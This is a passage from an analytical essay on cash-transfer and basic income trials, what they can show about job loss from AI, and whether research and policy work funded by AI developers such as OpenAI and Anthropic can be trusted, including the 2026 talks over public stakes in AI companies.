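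Bruenig also argued that the American trials were not truly random because they relied on volunteers, whereas Finland could compel people to take part. But a lottery among volunteers still gives a fair comparison, although the result may not hold for people who would never volunteer. The German participants also volunteered and reported large gains, so volunteering doesn't explain why the American trials found so little. Finland also could not compel people to answer questions about their wellbeing, and only about 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the control group did. If contented recipients were more willing to answer, the survey would have exaggerated the benefit.

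In her reply, Piper agreed that every rich country needs cash benefits, but asked whether the next dollar would do more good as cash than as housing or health care. She wrote that federal payments to individuals had grown from 4.8 percent of the American economy in 1969 to about 12 percent in 2024, while the share of people in poverty after those payments had only halved. The economist Arnold Kling responded to her in *Cash Transfers Fail?*.

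Kling pointed out that governments have spent trillions of dollars on education, health care and housing without testing those programmes as strictly. So the trials alone can't show that Piper's alternatives would do better.

Bruenig's standard is more relevant for people who lose their jobs to AI. A laid-off accountant needs something to live on, much as a retiree does, and a payment that covers her rent has served its main purpose even if her health and mood stay the same. Piper's evidence still gives reason to doubt that cash can make up for the other things a job provides.

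### Why the trials say little about job loss from AI

In an article about AI and work for a network of basic income supporters, Mureithi said the Texas and Illinois results challenge the claim that payments inevitably make people unwilling to work. The results do challenge that claim for people on low incomes who could find jobs and knew the payments would stop.

Trial participants got the cash on top of their wages, but displaced workers would get it in place of wages. The payments raised household income by about 40 percent in Texas and Illinois and by 46 to 110 percent in Germany. Someone who loses an $80,000 job and receives $12,000 a year has 85 percent less income. The trials therefore offer no direct evidence about how people behave when they become much poorer and are then partly compensated.

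The number of available jobs matters just as much. Bernhard and colleagues use a model in which each person receives job offers at a rate λ, people accept a share p of them, and jobs end at a rate η. Employment, the share of people in work, then settles at λp ÷ (λp + η). If offers arrive at a rate of 0.4 a month, people accept half, and 2 percent of jobs end each month, employment is 0.20 ÷ 0.22, or 90.9 percent. If cash makes people choosier and they accept only 45 percent of offers, employment falls by less than one percentage point, to 90 percent.

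If AI cut job offers by nine-tenths, employment without the cash would be 50 percent, and the same choosiness would lower it to 47.4 percent. That drop of 2.6 points is almost three times the drop before offers were cut. But in the model, each offer is meant for one person. If there are only 50 jobs for every 100 people, a job that one person turns down goes to someone else, and the cash has no effect on employment. A government can't learn which of these cases it would face from a trial carried out when jobs are plentiful. Bernhard and colleagues hold the rate of job offers fixed because 107 recipients could not change it in a country of more than 80 million.

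Karl Widerquist, the philosopher who thought Musk's plan too hopeful, made a related criticism in his 2018 book *A Critical Analysis of Basic Income Experiments*. He argued that trials measure how workers respond to the money but not how employers would then react. If a national basic income led many people to quit bad jobs, employers would have to raise pay, which would draw some of them back. A small trial can't raise wages, so it may exaggerate the fall in work and miss the better pay that supporters hope for. He also warned that people who want to know whether a basic income is a good policy can easily mistake the few effects a trial measures for an answer.

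Widerquist's argument about wages depends on employers needing the workers. Where AI can do the job, or many people are competing for it, a worker who threatens to quit has little bargaining power. The payments might then not raise wages, and the fall in work that the trials measured would be a poor guide for a different reason.

The closest test of wider economic effects comes from rural Kenya. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that gave cash in randomly chosen villages and measured the effects on neighbours and shops as well as recipients. The payments were worth over 15 percent of the local economy, and Jain Family Institute's *Johannes Haushofer* puts their total at $11 million over two years. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, households that received nothing also gained, and prices barely rose.

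That result probably reflects an economy with spare capacity, where shopkeepers could sell more without raising prices. If AI put many people out of work, the economy would have idle labour too, so the Kenyan result may be more relevant than it first appears. Housing is probably an exception, because American cities add homes slowly. If every tenant had another $1,000 a month, landlords could take part of it by raising rents.

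The Kenyan money also came from donors outside the villages. No one in any of the seven trials paid a new tax for the payments. Giving 250 million American adults $12,000 a year would cost $3 trillion a year, and most of it would have to come from people with jobs and companies that use AI. Their response to the tax could matter more than anything the recipients do.

The wellbeing results are also hard to apply to job loss from AI. In the German trial, the people whose wellbeing improved nearly all had jobs and mostly kept them. *Would a universal basic income (UBI) work?* notes that recipients in the Texas and Illinois trial also moved up relative to other people, an advantage that would vanish if everyone got the money. Being out of work could feel less shameful when many neighbours are too, or it could feel more hopeless, and none of these trials can show which.

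### What longer pilots could settle

Anthropic has asked researchers for longer pilots that pay people enough to live on, and these could fill some of the gaps. Sara Kimberlin of Stanford told Scientific American that three years is too short to undo health problems that built up over a lifetime. A ten-year trial could track recipients' health and show how their children turn out. It could also show whether people, like the families in Seattle and Denver, cut their work more when they have longer to plan.

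Researchers could get closer to the AI case by enrolling workers as they lose jobs that AI now does, paying half of them most of their old wage for five years, and giving the other half ordinary unemployment benefits. This would test cash as a replacement for wages. At $50,000 a year each, 500 recipients would cost $125 million over five years, more than half of Anthropic's research fund. The experiment would be more useful if some workers got wage insurance or training that cost the same. The Editors' *How "Effective" Is Guaranteed Income?* argues that governments have to weigh cash against other spending or lower taxes, and most trials compare it only with little or no cash.

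Paying a whole town would reveal some effects on rents, wages and attitudes to work. Giving 10,000 adults $1,000 a month for five years would cost $600 million, which is more than the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic have together pledged for research and related work. One town would also not be enough, because a factory closure or a new warehouse there could outweigh the effect of the cash. The same trial at Kenyan payment levels would cost about $14 million, but Kenyan villages are a poor substitute for an American city that has lost its office jobs.

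Alaska's dividend provides some evidence that a pilot can't, because it has no end date and has had decades to affect the local economy. Bernhard and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jones and Marinescu, which found that the dividend left overall employment unchanged, while the share of people working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend was only about $134 a month in 2019, and Alaskans did not have to pay a new income tax for it because oil money built the fund.

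A pilot with an end date cannot test how people would respond to a payment they expect to last for life. A 30-year-old who knows that her cheques will stop at 35 has good reason to keep her skills up, and a trial would record her as someone whom cash did not discourage from working. *Google Gets Behind Guaranteed Income to Relieve Homelessness on Its Home Turf* quotes Oren Cass, a conservative critic who fears that a permanent national system would create the wrong incentives as people decide what to do with their lives. He may be wrong, but a five-year trial could not show that, nor could it show whether voters would keep paying the taxes once most of them no longer worked.

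## Can research paid for by an interested party be trusted?

The limits of the trials so far come mostly from their cost and length, and would exist whoever paid. A sponsor with a stake in the subject may also produce studies with more favorable results than independent ones would have, or fund only questions whose answers cannot hurt it. Showing that these funding effects occurred requires separate evidence. Assigning participants by lottery and registering studies publicly protect fairly well against distorted results, but they do not stop a sponsor from avoiding unwelcome questions.

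### Distorted answers

The best evidence on whether funding distorts results comes from medicine, where researchers can compare company-funded trials with many independent ones. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other backers. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published the review. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

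Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions were 0.83 times as likely to match their own results, though that figure comes from only six papers. So some of the favourable slant came from how researchers wrote up their results.

The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found no gap between sponsored and other studies in how they randomized patients, kept track of them or reported their planned outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at hiding who had received the real treatment. A sponsor can pass these checks and still tilt a trial by choosing a weak comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different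 dose of the same drug.

Companies might also pay mainly for trials of drugs that were already likely to work, which would produce more favorable results without any distortion. That would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies fit their results less well.

The drug figures probably overstate the risk for a cash trial, because a drug maker knows which result it wants, whereas OpenAI does not sell cash payments and it is hard to say which result would suit it. Evidence that recipients thrive would make job losses from AI look easier to bear, but evidence that many quit work would give governments a reason to drop basic income, along with any tax on AI companies to fund it.

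The comparison with drug trials fits some of OpenResearch's newer work much better. In *What would happen if we asked bigger questions?*, OpenResearch says it is launching research on whether access to AI tools, paired with education, can reduce social divides. Sam Altman sits on the lab's board and runs a company that sells such tools, so a favourable finding would directly help his business.

### Convenient questions

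Evidence that sponsors influence which topics researchers study comes from many industries. Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of the problem in 2018. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) lists tobacco, pharmaceutical, food, mining, chemical and alcohol companies among those whose tactics the review covered.

Nineteen of the studies compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies favour research on products and activities they can sell. Seven used internal company documents, which showed firms reshaping whole fields around topics that supported their legal and policy positions. In the other ten, researchers described their own experience, and they generally knew that a sponsor might influence their priorities.

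Food research shows how this can mislead people. In another study by Fabbri and colleagues, 40 percent of the projects sponsored by food companies dealt with lack of exercise and 10 percent with highly processed food. Even if every exercise study was sound, someone who read all of this research might still underrate diet as a cause of obesity. These counts can't prove that the money caused the pattern, because companies may seek out scientists who already study exercise. The internal documents are stronger evidence, but they are available mainly for industries that have been taken to court.

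*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies to the tobacco industry, the best-documented of these cases. In 1954 American cigarette makers promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with the people who protect public health, and set up a research body. By 1986 it claimed to have spent over $130 million on independent research that led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of that money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that smoking is dangerous and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

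Abdalla and Abdalla traced the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding could be traced, 19 (58 percent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company, a category that included Google and OpenAI. Counting student fellowships and past jobs, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie to such a company. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that Google itself had treated a funder's interest as a reason to distrust research. It dismissed a critical group's work because the group was funded by Oracle, which stood to gain from hurting Google.

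These percentages show how many professors had been exposed to company money. They don't show whether the money affected their work, because Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. They also counted one small award the same as years of support. They could not trace the funding of another 16 ethics researchers, and if none of those had taken company money, the 58 percent would fall to 39. They studied only computer scientists at four elite universities, whereas most people who run cash trials are economists and other social scientists.

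Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge limits to the tobacco comparison. They write that they can't prove any intent to manipulate, since only lawsuits revealed the cigarette makers' motives, and that most people think technology has done more good than harm. They chose tobacco partly because it provokes a gut reaction that makes academics look harder at their own funding. Provoking that reaction is a fair way to start an argument, but it adds no evidence against AI developers.

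### How independent was the OpenResearch trial?

The trial in Texas and Illinois does well on most tests of whether its answers can be trusted. Vivalt and colleagues registered it with the American Economic Association and wrote six separate analysis plans, on subjects such as employment, time use and housing. They also committed to correct for multiple tests according to the plan in which each outcome first appeared, so they could not make a weak result look stronger by moving it into a different paper.

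Their paper on employment includes several pages of changes to the plan, and two of those changes affect its headline result. The researchers had planned to summarise labour supply with an index combining employment and hours worked. After they had the first round of outcome interviews, they made employment the headline result instead because it was easier to interpret. Employment fell slightly more than hours did relative to the control group, so if anything the change made the payments look a little worse.

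The other change worked in the opposite direction. The plan was to use official records rather than surveys where records were available, but the researchers combined the two. Read strictly, the plan required wage reports alone, which would have put the fall in employment at 6.6 points instead of 4.1. The researchers published both figures. A team that wanted to protect a sponsor would probably have made these choices differently or left out the list of changes.

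Four of the six authors work at universities and do not depend on Altman for their jobs. The other two, Elizabeth Rhodes and Patrick Krause, work for OpenResearch. Rhodes also sits on its board, which has no members besides the founder and people from the lab.

OpenResearch's *Research organization with a startup mentality* lists a more varied group of outside advisers. They include Natalie Foster, who co-chairs the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, and Michael Strain of the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Including people with strong opinions on both sides is a reasonable safeguard. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that everyone brings beliefs to research, but that company money amplifies one set of interests. By that argument, Foster's convictions are less worrying than Altman's position.

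Some of the researchers' funding came from federal grants rather than from Altman or the other donors. But the employment paper's acknowledgments do not state whether its unnamed private donors had any say over publication, which is the largest gap in the record of the trial's independence.

Outsiders can check much of the work. OpenResearch has posted its questionnaires, analysis plans and working papers, along with a public file of three years of survey answers from the 3,000 participants. The wage reports are harder to access, because the researchers had to analyse them inside two separate secure systems, one for each state. Someone with only the survey file could test the 2.3-point fall in employment found in the surveys, but not the headline 4.1-point fall.

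The researchers also published the unwelcome fall in employment, and OpenResearch wrote in its own summary that the limits of cash matter as much as its benefits. The more flattering account came from an advocate, the Economic Security Project. Its *New OpenResearch Results Further Prove Guaranteed Income's Critical Role in Supporting Families* (2024), published the day the results appeared, credited the payments with encouraging entrepreneurship, although recipients were not detectably more likely to start a business.

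Pathways to Work, a US government website that assesses studies of employment programmes, has also rated the trial. All eight listed findings have the grade "High", which expresses confidence that the programme caused the result. The site leaves out findings with a low grade but includes moderate ones, so not every finding it lists is graded "High". By the eleventh quarter, 54.3 percent of recipients appeared in the wage reports, compared with 61.3 percent of the control group, and recipients earned $1,141 less in that quarter. These are among the least flattering figures from the trial, and a government office with no tie to the donors judged them reliable.

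### The dispute over transparency

Critics have complained more about the lack of openness at OpenAI's nonprofit than about the research it helped to fund. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI's Nonprofit Governance* reports that an open letter calling for transparency had more than 100 signatories, including former OpenAI staff and Nobel laureates.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, credits the nonprofit with some progress on its charitable goals. It also sees early signs that the nonprofit is overseeing the company less closely than intended in the restructuring agreements, and notes that much of the relevant information is not public.

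Overlapping boards are a related problem. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, critics compare the OpenAI Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which also controls a large company but has a fully independent board and long-established habits of openness. The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI have essentially the same board, so the people who choose the Foundation's research would also be responsible for a business that the research might embarrass.

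Public filings can clear up some suspicions. In 2023 Elon Musk posted a ChatGPT conversation that raised the possibility that OpenAI had used its nonprofit's resources to set up its business. TechCrunch checked the tax filings and reported in *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman's AI vision* (2023) that the original nonprofit had kept control of all its financial assets, worth tens of millions of dollars. But filings can omit important facts, such as who lent OpenResearch the money that disappeared from its debts in 2024.

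None of these complaints is evidence that anyone altered the trial's results. They matter more for future research, because a board that outsiders can't observe decides which questions to pay for.

### What the trial did not ask

In *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, the registered plan for the employment study, Vivalt, Bartik and colleagues justify the trial by pointing to inequality, stagnant wages and gaps in the American welfare system. Their introduction does not mention AI, which suggests they were pursuing their own questions about poverty and not simply Altman's.

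The design still limited what they could learn. They wrote that the study would inform debates about whether benefits should come as cash or in kind, and monthly or yearly. But every participant received monthly cash, either $1,000 or $50, so the trial could not directly compare cash with housing or health care, or monthly with yearly payments. A drug trial that tests the sponsor's product only against a placebo has the same weakness.

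The trial also left out any remedy that would have changed how companies develop or own AI. Governments could slow its deployment, strengthen workers' power to bargain over it, or take a share of the companies. Each would cost an AI developer more than funding a study of cash payments. Paying people who have lost their jobs does not limit how fast the developer can sell its product.

The trial's focus on cash has a partly innocent explanation. A lottery can give some people cash and others almost nothing, but it can't slow AI development for only some of a country's residents. Bargaining power is easier to test, since researchers could choose at random which workplaces get a staff council with a vote on new software. Ownership is easier still, since a third group of 1,000 people could have received $36,000 each in shares, at the same cost as three years of monthly cash. The limits of a lottery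 therefore don't explain why the trial left ownership out.

The 2026 programmes cover much more. Anthropic's *Economic Futures* includes research on what difference "worker voice" makes when firms organise work around AI, and on giving workers a stake in AI-driven growth before jobs disappear. It also calls for a consistent way to compare such policies with each other and with direct payments, which would fix the weak comparison in the earlier trials. Siddarth and Zaremba include publicly owned wealth funds and higher capital taxes in the OpenAI Foundation's list.

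Neither funder lists slower deployment among its priorities. Worker voice is also weaker than bargaining power, because a firm can consult its staff and then do what it had planned. Anthropic's field experiments could help study slower deployment if they varied how quickly firms introduce AI, as well as how. A company that sells AI would then be paying to find out whether its customers should buy it more slowly, which would be good evidence that its research agenda is open.

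### Who controls the 2026 research

A sponsor's influence over a study depends on three terms in the grant agreement: who selects the projects, who can delay or stop publication, and who owns the data. The announcements from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic mostly cover research subjects and funding amounts. Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page, for instance, does not set out publication rights or name the people who choose the grants. Readers will have to look for these terms in each study when it is published.

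Anthropic's earlier, smaller programme offered awards of $10,000 to $50,000 and asked recipients to present and share their findings within six months. Anthropic and the London School of Economics selected researchers for a symposium in London through a joint open call, so a university helped choose them. The six-month deadline and the new fund's preference for publishing at milestones make it harder to withhold a result, though a sponsor could still ask for changes before publication.

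The OpenAI Foundation plans to do some of its work directly as well as through grants. It would be both funder and researcher in those projects, so outside access to the data would matter more than it does for a university study.

OpenAI itself, rather than the Foundation, runs a third programme with tighter terms. In June, OpenAI (2026) asked economists for proposals to study AI's effects on workers and firms. Researchers share interim findings with the company and publish through an agreed review process. The review might only protect customers' private information, but if researchers can't publish over OpenAI's objection, it could also let the company hold back an awkward paper.

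OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange* (2026) says the company judges proposals on their fit with its priorities as well as on rigour and feasibility. OpenAI has separately given grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* describes these grants as a way to test, challenge and build on ideas that the company published in April. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting challenges, but it wrote the list of ideas, and research on a remedy that isn't on the list has less chance of a grant.

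Data ownership will be a growing problem because AI developers hold records of how people use their products. Abdalla and Abdalla note that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open systems they protect as trade secrets. They prefer laws that would force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. A sponsor could also pay into a common fund and let a public agency choose the projects. This would do more than disclosure to separate the sponsor's money from the choice of research questions, since disclosure only makes readers aware of a conflict.

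### A checklist for sponsored trials

- Which remedies could the same money have tested, and who decided to leave them out?
- What did the control group get? A trial against almost nothing can't show that the treatment beats a rival use of the money.
- Did the researchers register their main outcomes before they saw the data, and do they explain every later change?
- Do any of the authors work for the sponsor, or for an organisation whose board includes the sponsor?
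- Can the sponsor block, delay or edit the paper? A general promise of independence is worth less than the wording of the contract.
- Can an outsider get the data behind the headline number, and not just the data behind the easier ones?
- Do the press release and summary compare recipients with the control group, or only with their own past?
- Which result would have cost the sponsor the most, and would the researchers have been free to publish it?

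## Has the funding changed what governments consider?

Sound research can still serve its sponsor by leading governments to consider some remedies and overlook others. AI developers' spending on cash trials has had little visible effect on which remedies governments consider. Their direct contact with officials has probably had more effect. That contact has mainly concerned public ownership of AI companies, which none of the trials tested.

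Agenda-setting means influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that governments take up an idea when a problem becomes pressing, a worked-out remedy is available and the political mood is favourable. A donor can rarely create the problem or the mood, but it can pay to develop the remedy. If unemployment doubled next year, legislators would look for proposals that came with cost estimates, trial results and experts who could testify, and they might never hear of a remedy that nobody had paid to develop.

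### How gifts can influence officials

This influence is hard to measure because officials leave no record of the ideas they never considered. Marianne Bertrand, an economist at the University of Chicago, and her co-authors have measured something close to it in two studies of corporate charity.

In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) tested whether charitable foundations funded by America's largest companies gave more to charities in a House of Representatives member's district when that member joined a committee that mattered to the company. They used tax returns to track the foundations' giving, lobbying disclosures to identify the issues each company cared about, and committee lists to see which members dealt with those issues. Following the same company and district over time rules out some innocent explanations, such as a bank giving more in New York because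 many of its staff live there.

When the committees of a member of Congress covered 10 percent more of a company's issues, the company foundation's gifts to the member's district rose by about 0.4 percent. Donations from the company's political action committee (PAC), which gives money to election campaigns, rose by about 6.4 percent. Bertrand and colleagues assumed that PAC money is entirely political, and that charitable gifts would respond just as strongly to committee seats if they were entirely political too. They divided the first response by the second (0.040 ÷ 0.637) and estimated that about 6.3 percent of corporate giving is political.

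That share of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 is $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in that election cycle. The estimate depends on the assumption that a committee seat makes a charitable gift and a campaign donation more useful to the company by the same proportion. If the seat did twice as much for the campaign donation, the political share of charity would double from 6.3 to 12.6 percent. The study also found that a nonprofit was more than four times as likely to get a corporate foundation grant if a politician sat on its board. It did not measure what the companies got in return.

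*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to showing a return. It examined public comments on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2016. Federal agencies have to publish drafts of most rules and consider the comments before finalizing them. In the year after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' were. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

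Companies may be buying these comments, or they may be giving money to groups that already agree with them when a rule that matters to both is open for comment. Bertrand and colleagues found that a nonprofit's comments were more similar to a company's right after a gift from that company than at other times, which fits the first explanation better but does not prove it. Either way, the gifts can mislead an agency. An official who hears the same view from a company and three charities may count four independent opinions if nobody mentions the grants.

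In one of their examples, Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as "unclear".

OpenAI's policy grants are the closest parallel among AI developers. In August 2026 OpenAI divided $1 million among 14 projects, an average of about $71,000 each, after more than 400 people and organisations responded to its call. The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Progressive Policy Institute, which all try to influence American lawmakers. The Tax Foundation will compare ways of taxing an economy changed by AI, and OpenAI could end up paying some of those taxes.

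OpenAI published its list of recipients, so an official can find out about the money, whereas the grants in the Bertrand studies were hard to trace. Those studies covered the foundations of large, established companies, and about 94 percent of the giving showed no political pattern. The 6.3 percent figure is therefore not a reliable guide to Anthropic's $200 million. *Hall of Mirrors* also looked at rules that agencies had already proposed, which is a later stage than deciding what to propose.

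In a few years, researchers could use the same method to study AI developers. They would compare OpenAI's statements to Congress and federal agencies with those the 14 grantees made before and after the grants.

### City pilots and state bans

Technology donors helped put cash payments on the agenda of American cities. Michael Tubbs, then mayor of Stockton, California, planned his city's trial with $1 million from Chris Hughes's Economic Security Project. In 2020 Tubbs founded Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, and Jack Dorsey gave it $18 million that year. Few American mayors had considered paying residents a monthly sum before Stockton did it. Within a few years dozens of cities had pilots, many run by mayors in the network.

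Hughes and Dorsey do not build AI models, though, and their money paid for only part of the expansion. Most of the growth came after March 2021, once cities had federal pandemic relief to spend. That summer, California's legislature added $35 million for pilots that would favour pregnant women and young people leaving foster care. Private gifts probably made the idea respectable, but it spread because public money was available. Cities have to spend the last of the federal money by the end of 2026, so many pilots are ending. Cook County, which includes Chicago, funded a continuing programme in its own 2026 budget.

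The trial in Texas and Illinois cannot have caused this growth, because most of the pilots had already started when its researchers published their first results in July 2024. Illinois changed its law so that participants could keep their public benefits, but no American government is known to have set up a payment scheme because of the trial.

Opponents of cash payments have changed more laws. By mid-2024 Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota had banned guaranteed income programmes run by local governments. The Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative think tank in Florida, campaigned for such bans, so donors who dislike the idea have been setting agendas too. These bans were in place before the Texas and Illinois results came out, so the legislators who passed them could not have been reacting to the evidence that recipients worked less.

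Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, planned to use $20.5 million of its federal pandemic money to pay more than 1,900 poor households $500 a month for 18 months. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, sued in April 2024, arguing that the payments broke a clause in the Texas constitution against giving public money away to individuals. The state's supreme court stopped the payments while the case continued, and wrote that the programme raised serious doubts under that clause.

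The bans and the Texas case restrict what public bodies can do with public money. A nonprofit could probably still run a privately funded trial in any of these states. If cities there want evidence about cash payments, they may have to rely on private donors, and AI developers now have more money to give for this kind of research than anyone else. That would give the companies more influence over which questions researchers ask, even though the companies had nothing to do with the bans.

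### Two company plans for an economy with less work

While cities were running out of money for cash pilots, AI developers were writing about ownership. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper of about a dozen pages. Its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". They range from a shorter working week to treating access to AI as a right. According to The Decoder, the paper also proposes raising capital gains taxes on top earners.

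The main proposal for sharing wealth in OpenAI's paper is a public wealth fund. Gardels quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. As for where the money would come from, the paper proposes only that policymakers and AI companies work out together how to "best seed the Fund". It gives no figure for OpenAI's contribution.

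Two months later Anthropic (2026) published its more detailed *Economic Policy Framework*. The table lists its recommendations for each of three levels of unemployment. Fortune (2026) noted that the actual unemployment rate was 4.3 percent at the time.

| Unemployment | Main proposals | Cash payments |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep staff | None beyond wage insurance |
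| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, help for the hardest-hit industries, rules to slow the loss of jobs | Monthly relief for people whose benefits have run out and for new workers who can't find a job |
| Above historical peaks | New taxes, public jobs in care and education, longer income support | Possibly universal basic income, among several options |

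Gizmodo takes the top level to mean more than 25 percent, roughly the rate during the Great Depression. On that reading, unemployment would have to rise almost sixfold before Anthropic would consider a basic income, and even then the company is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Under its plan, as unemployment lasts longer, benefits would stop depending on a person's old wage and move towards the same floor for everyone. A country that followed the plan could come close to a guaranteed income by adjusting unemployment insurance, without voting for a new programme.

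The framework also goes further than Anthropic's research fund in addressing the speed of change. At around 10 percent unemployment, the company would support regulations and incentives that slow the loss of jobs, provided they applied to every firm. This is one of the few cases where an AI developer has accepted a remedy that could reduce its own sales. But Anthropic would not offer this support until unemployment had more than doubled.

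Neither the cash trials nor the money behind them seems to have influenced this framework much. Its 30 footnotes cite a Canadian experiment with wage insurance, a large evaluation of federal job training, and research on unemployment benefits during the pandemic, but no guaranteed income trial. The framework is a plan for mass unemployment from one of the leading AI developers, yet it doesn't mention the trial that OpenAI's nonprofit and Sam Altman helped to fund, which was the largest of its kind in the United States in decades.

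Some of the influence probably ran from the government to Anthropic. The company wants to extend Trump Accounts, the existing investment accounts for newborn children, to adults and open them to AI companies' shares. Anthropic had earlier included public wealth funds in a list of policy ideas that it did not necessarily endorse. By June, it was recommending a version of shared ownership that the administration had already started to build.

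### Talks over public stakes

Altman had for years preferred giving people ownership to giving them cash, and he took the idea to Washington himself, starting with President Trump in early 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the talks were about AI companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for every household.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to compel AI companies to give the public a stake through a one-off 50 percent tax, paid in shares. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth. He introduced his bill, which had no cosponsors, on 18 June. Munis (2026) reported in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that it would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and that a seven-member commission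 would represent the public. Sanders expected the resulting fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American $1,000 a year.

Altman asked to meet Sanders in the week the senator announced his plan, and they talked for almost an hour. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* that Altman agreed the public should own part of AI companies but couldn't support 50 percent. He still offered to campaign with Sanders for the general idea. Sanders's office said Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main demands.

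Sanders and Altman can both say they favour public ownership, but they disagreed about control as well as money. Sanders wanted the public to hold half the shares so that it could make decisions, and his bill would give it votes and board seats. With half the votes, a government could block a product launch or a round of layoffs over Altman's objections. With a 5 percent stake, it would receive dividends but could be outvoted on everything.

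Trump endorsed the idea of a government stake a few days after Sanders did, and Semafor's *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) called them an "unusual duo". Trump told reporters on 5 June that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", and that AI executives would visit the White House to discuss it. By 22 June he was telling people that a stake would make them rich, as Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'*. Munis, citing Semafor, wrote that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported putting the shares in a public wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred Trump Accounts.

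David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected strongly, warning that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Lichtenberg adds that most of these companies lose money, so taxpayers who bought into them would be rescuing their investors. Sanders's answer, according to Munis, was that the public would be given its shares and so could not lose anything.

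OpenAI's offer of 5 percent of its shares became public in early July. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent and reports that the company had been discussing the plan with the White House for more than a year. As far as is publicly known in early December 2026, OpenAI has not handed over any shares and Congress has not passed Sanders's bill. In October, Anthropic chose a different approach, a fund of its own shares that it would control itself.

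This sequence shows that the companies had access. Altman raised the idea with Trump more than a year before the president endorsed it in public, and he got a private meeting with Sanders, its most prominent supporter in the Senate, within days. It does not show that he persuaded either of them. Trump's administration already held stakes in about 20 companies, by the Cato Institute's count, including 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Many of Trump's voters disliked AI companies, and Sanders has wanted to tax the rich for decades. At least one of them would probably have thought of taking a share of AI profits without Altman's help.

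Altman may have had more influence on the terms. Once a chief executive has offered 5 percent, an official who wants a quick agreement can take it, and 50 percent looks extreme. Negotiators often try to set the starting figure for this reason. This too is an inference, since no official has said publicly that OpenAI's offer changed the figure the White House had in mind.

OpenAI did not need to fund research to get its idea of a public stake considered, because it could reach the president directly. It had not tested the idea in a trial, and its nonprofit's $10.1 million for cash payments is not known to have come up in the talks.

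### The critics and the companies' replies

Some critics think the policy papers are designed to prevent regulation. Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing copy presented as policy. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) supports the charge by comparing the paper with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of the most powerful AI models and reports of serious incidents. OpenAI opposed the bill and urged the governor to veto it, which he did in 2024, but the company's 2026 paper calls for audits and incident reports.

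Salvaggio admits that OpenAI may simply have wanted these rules to come from Washington rather than a single state. His comparison is also about safety rules, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would fight a tax or a wealth fund. He objects to the fund itself because it would tie social programmes to the success of the AI industry. That is a real drawback, because a government that relied on AI dividends to pay its citizens would be reluctant to pass any law that lowered AI companies' profits.

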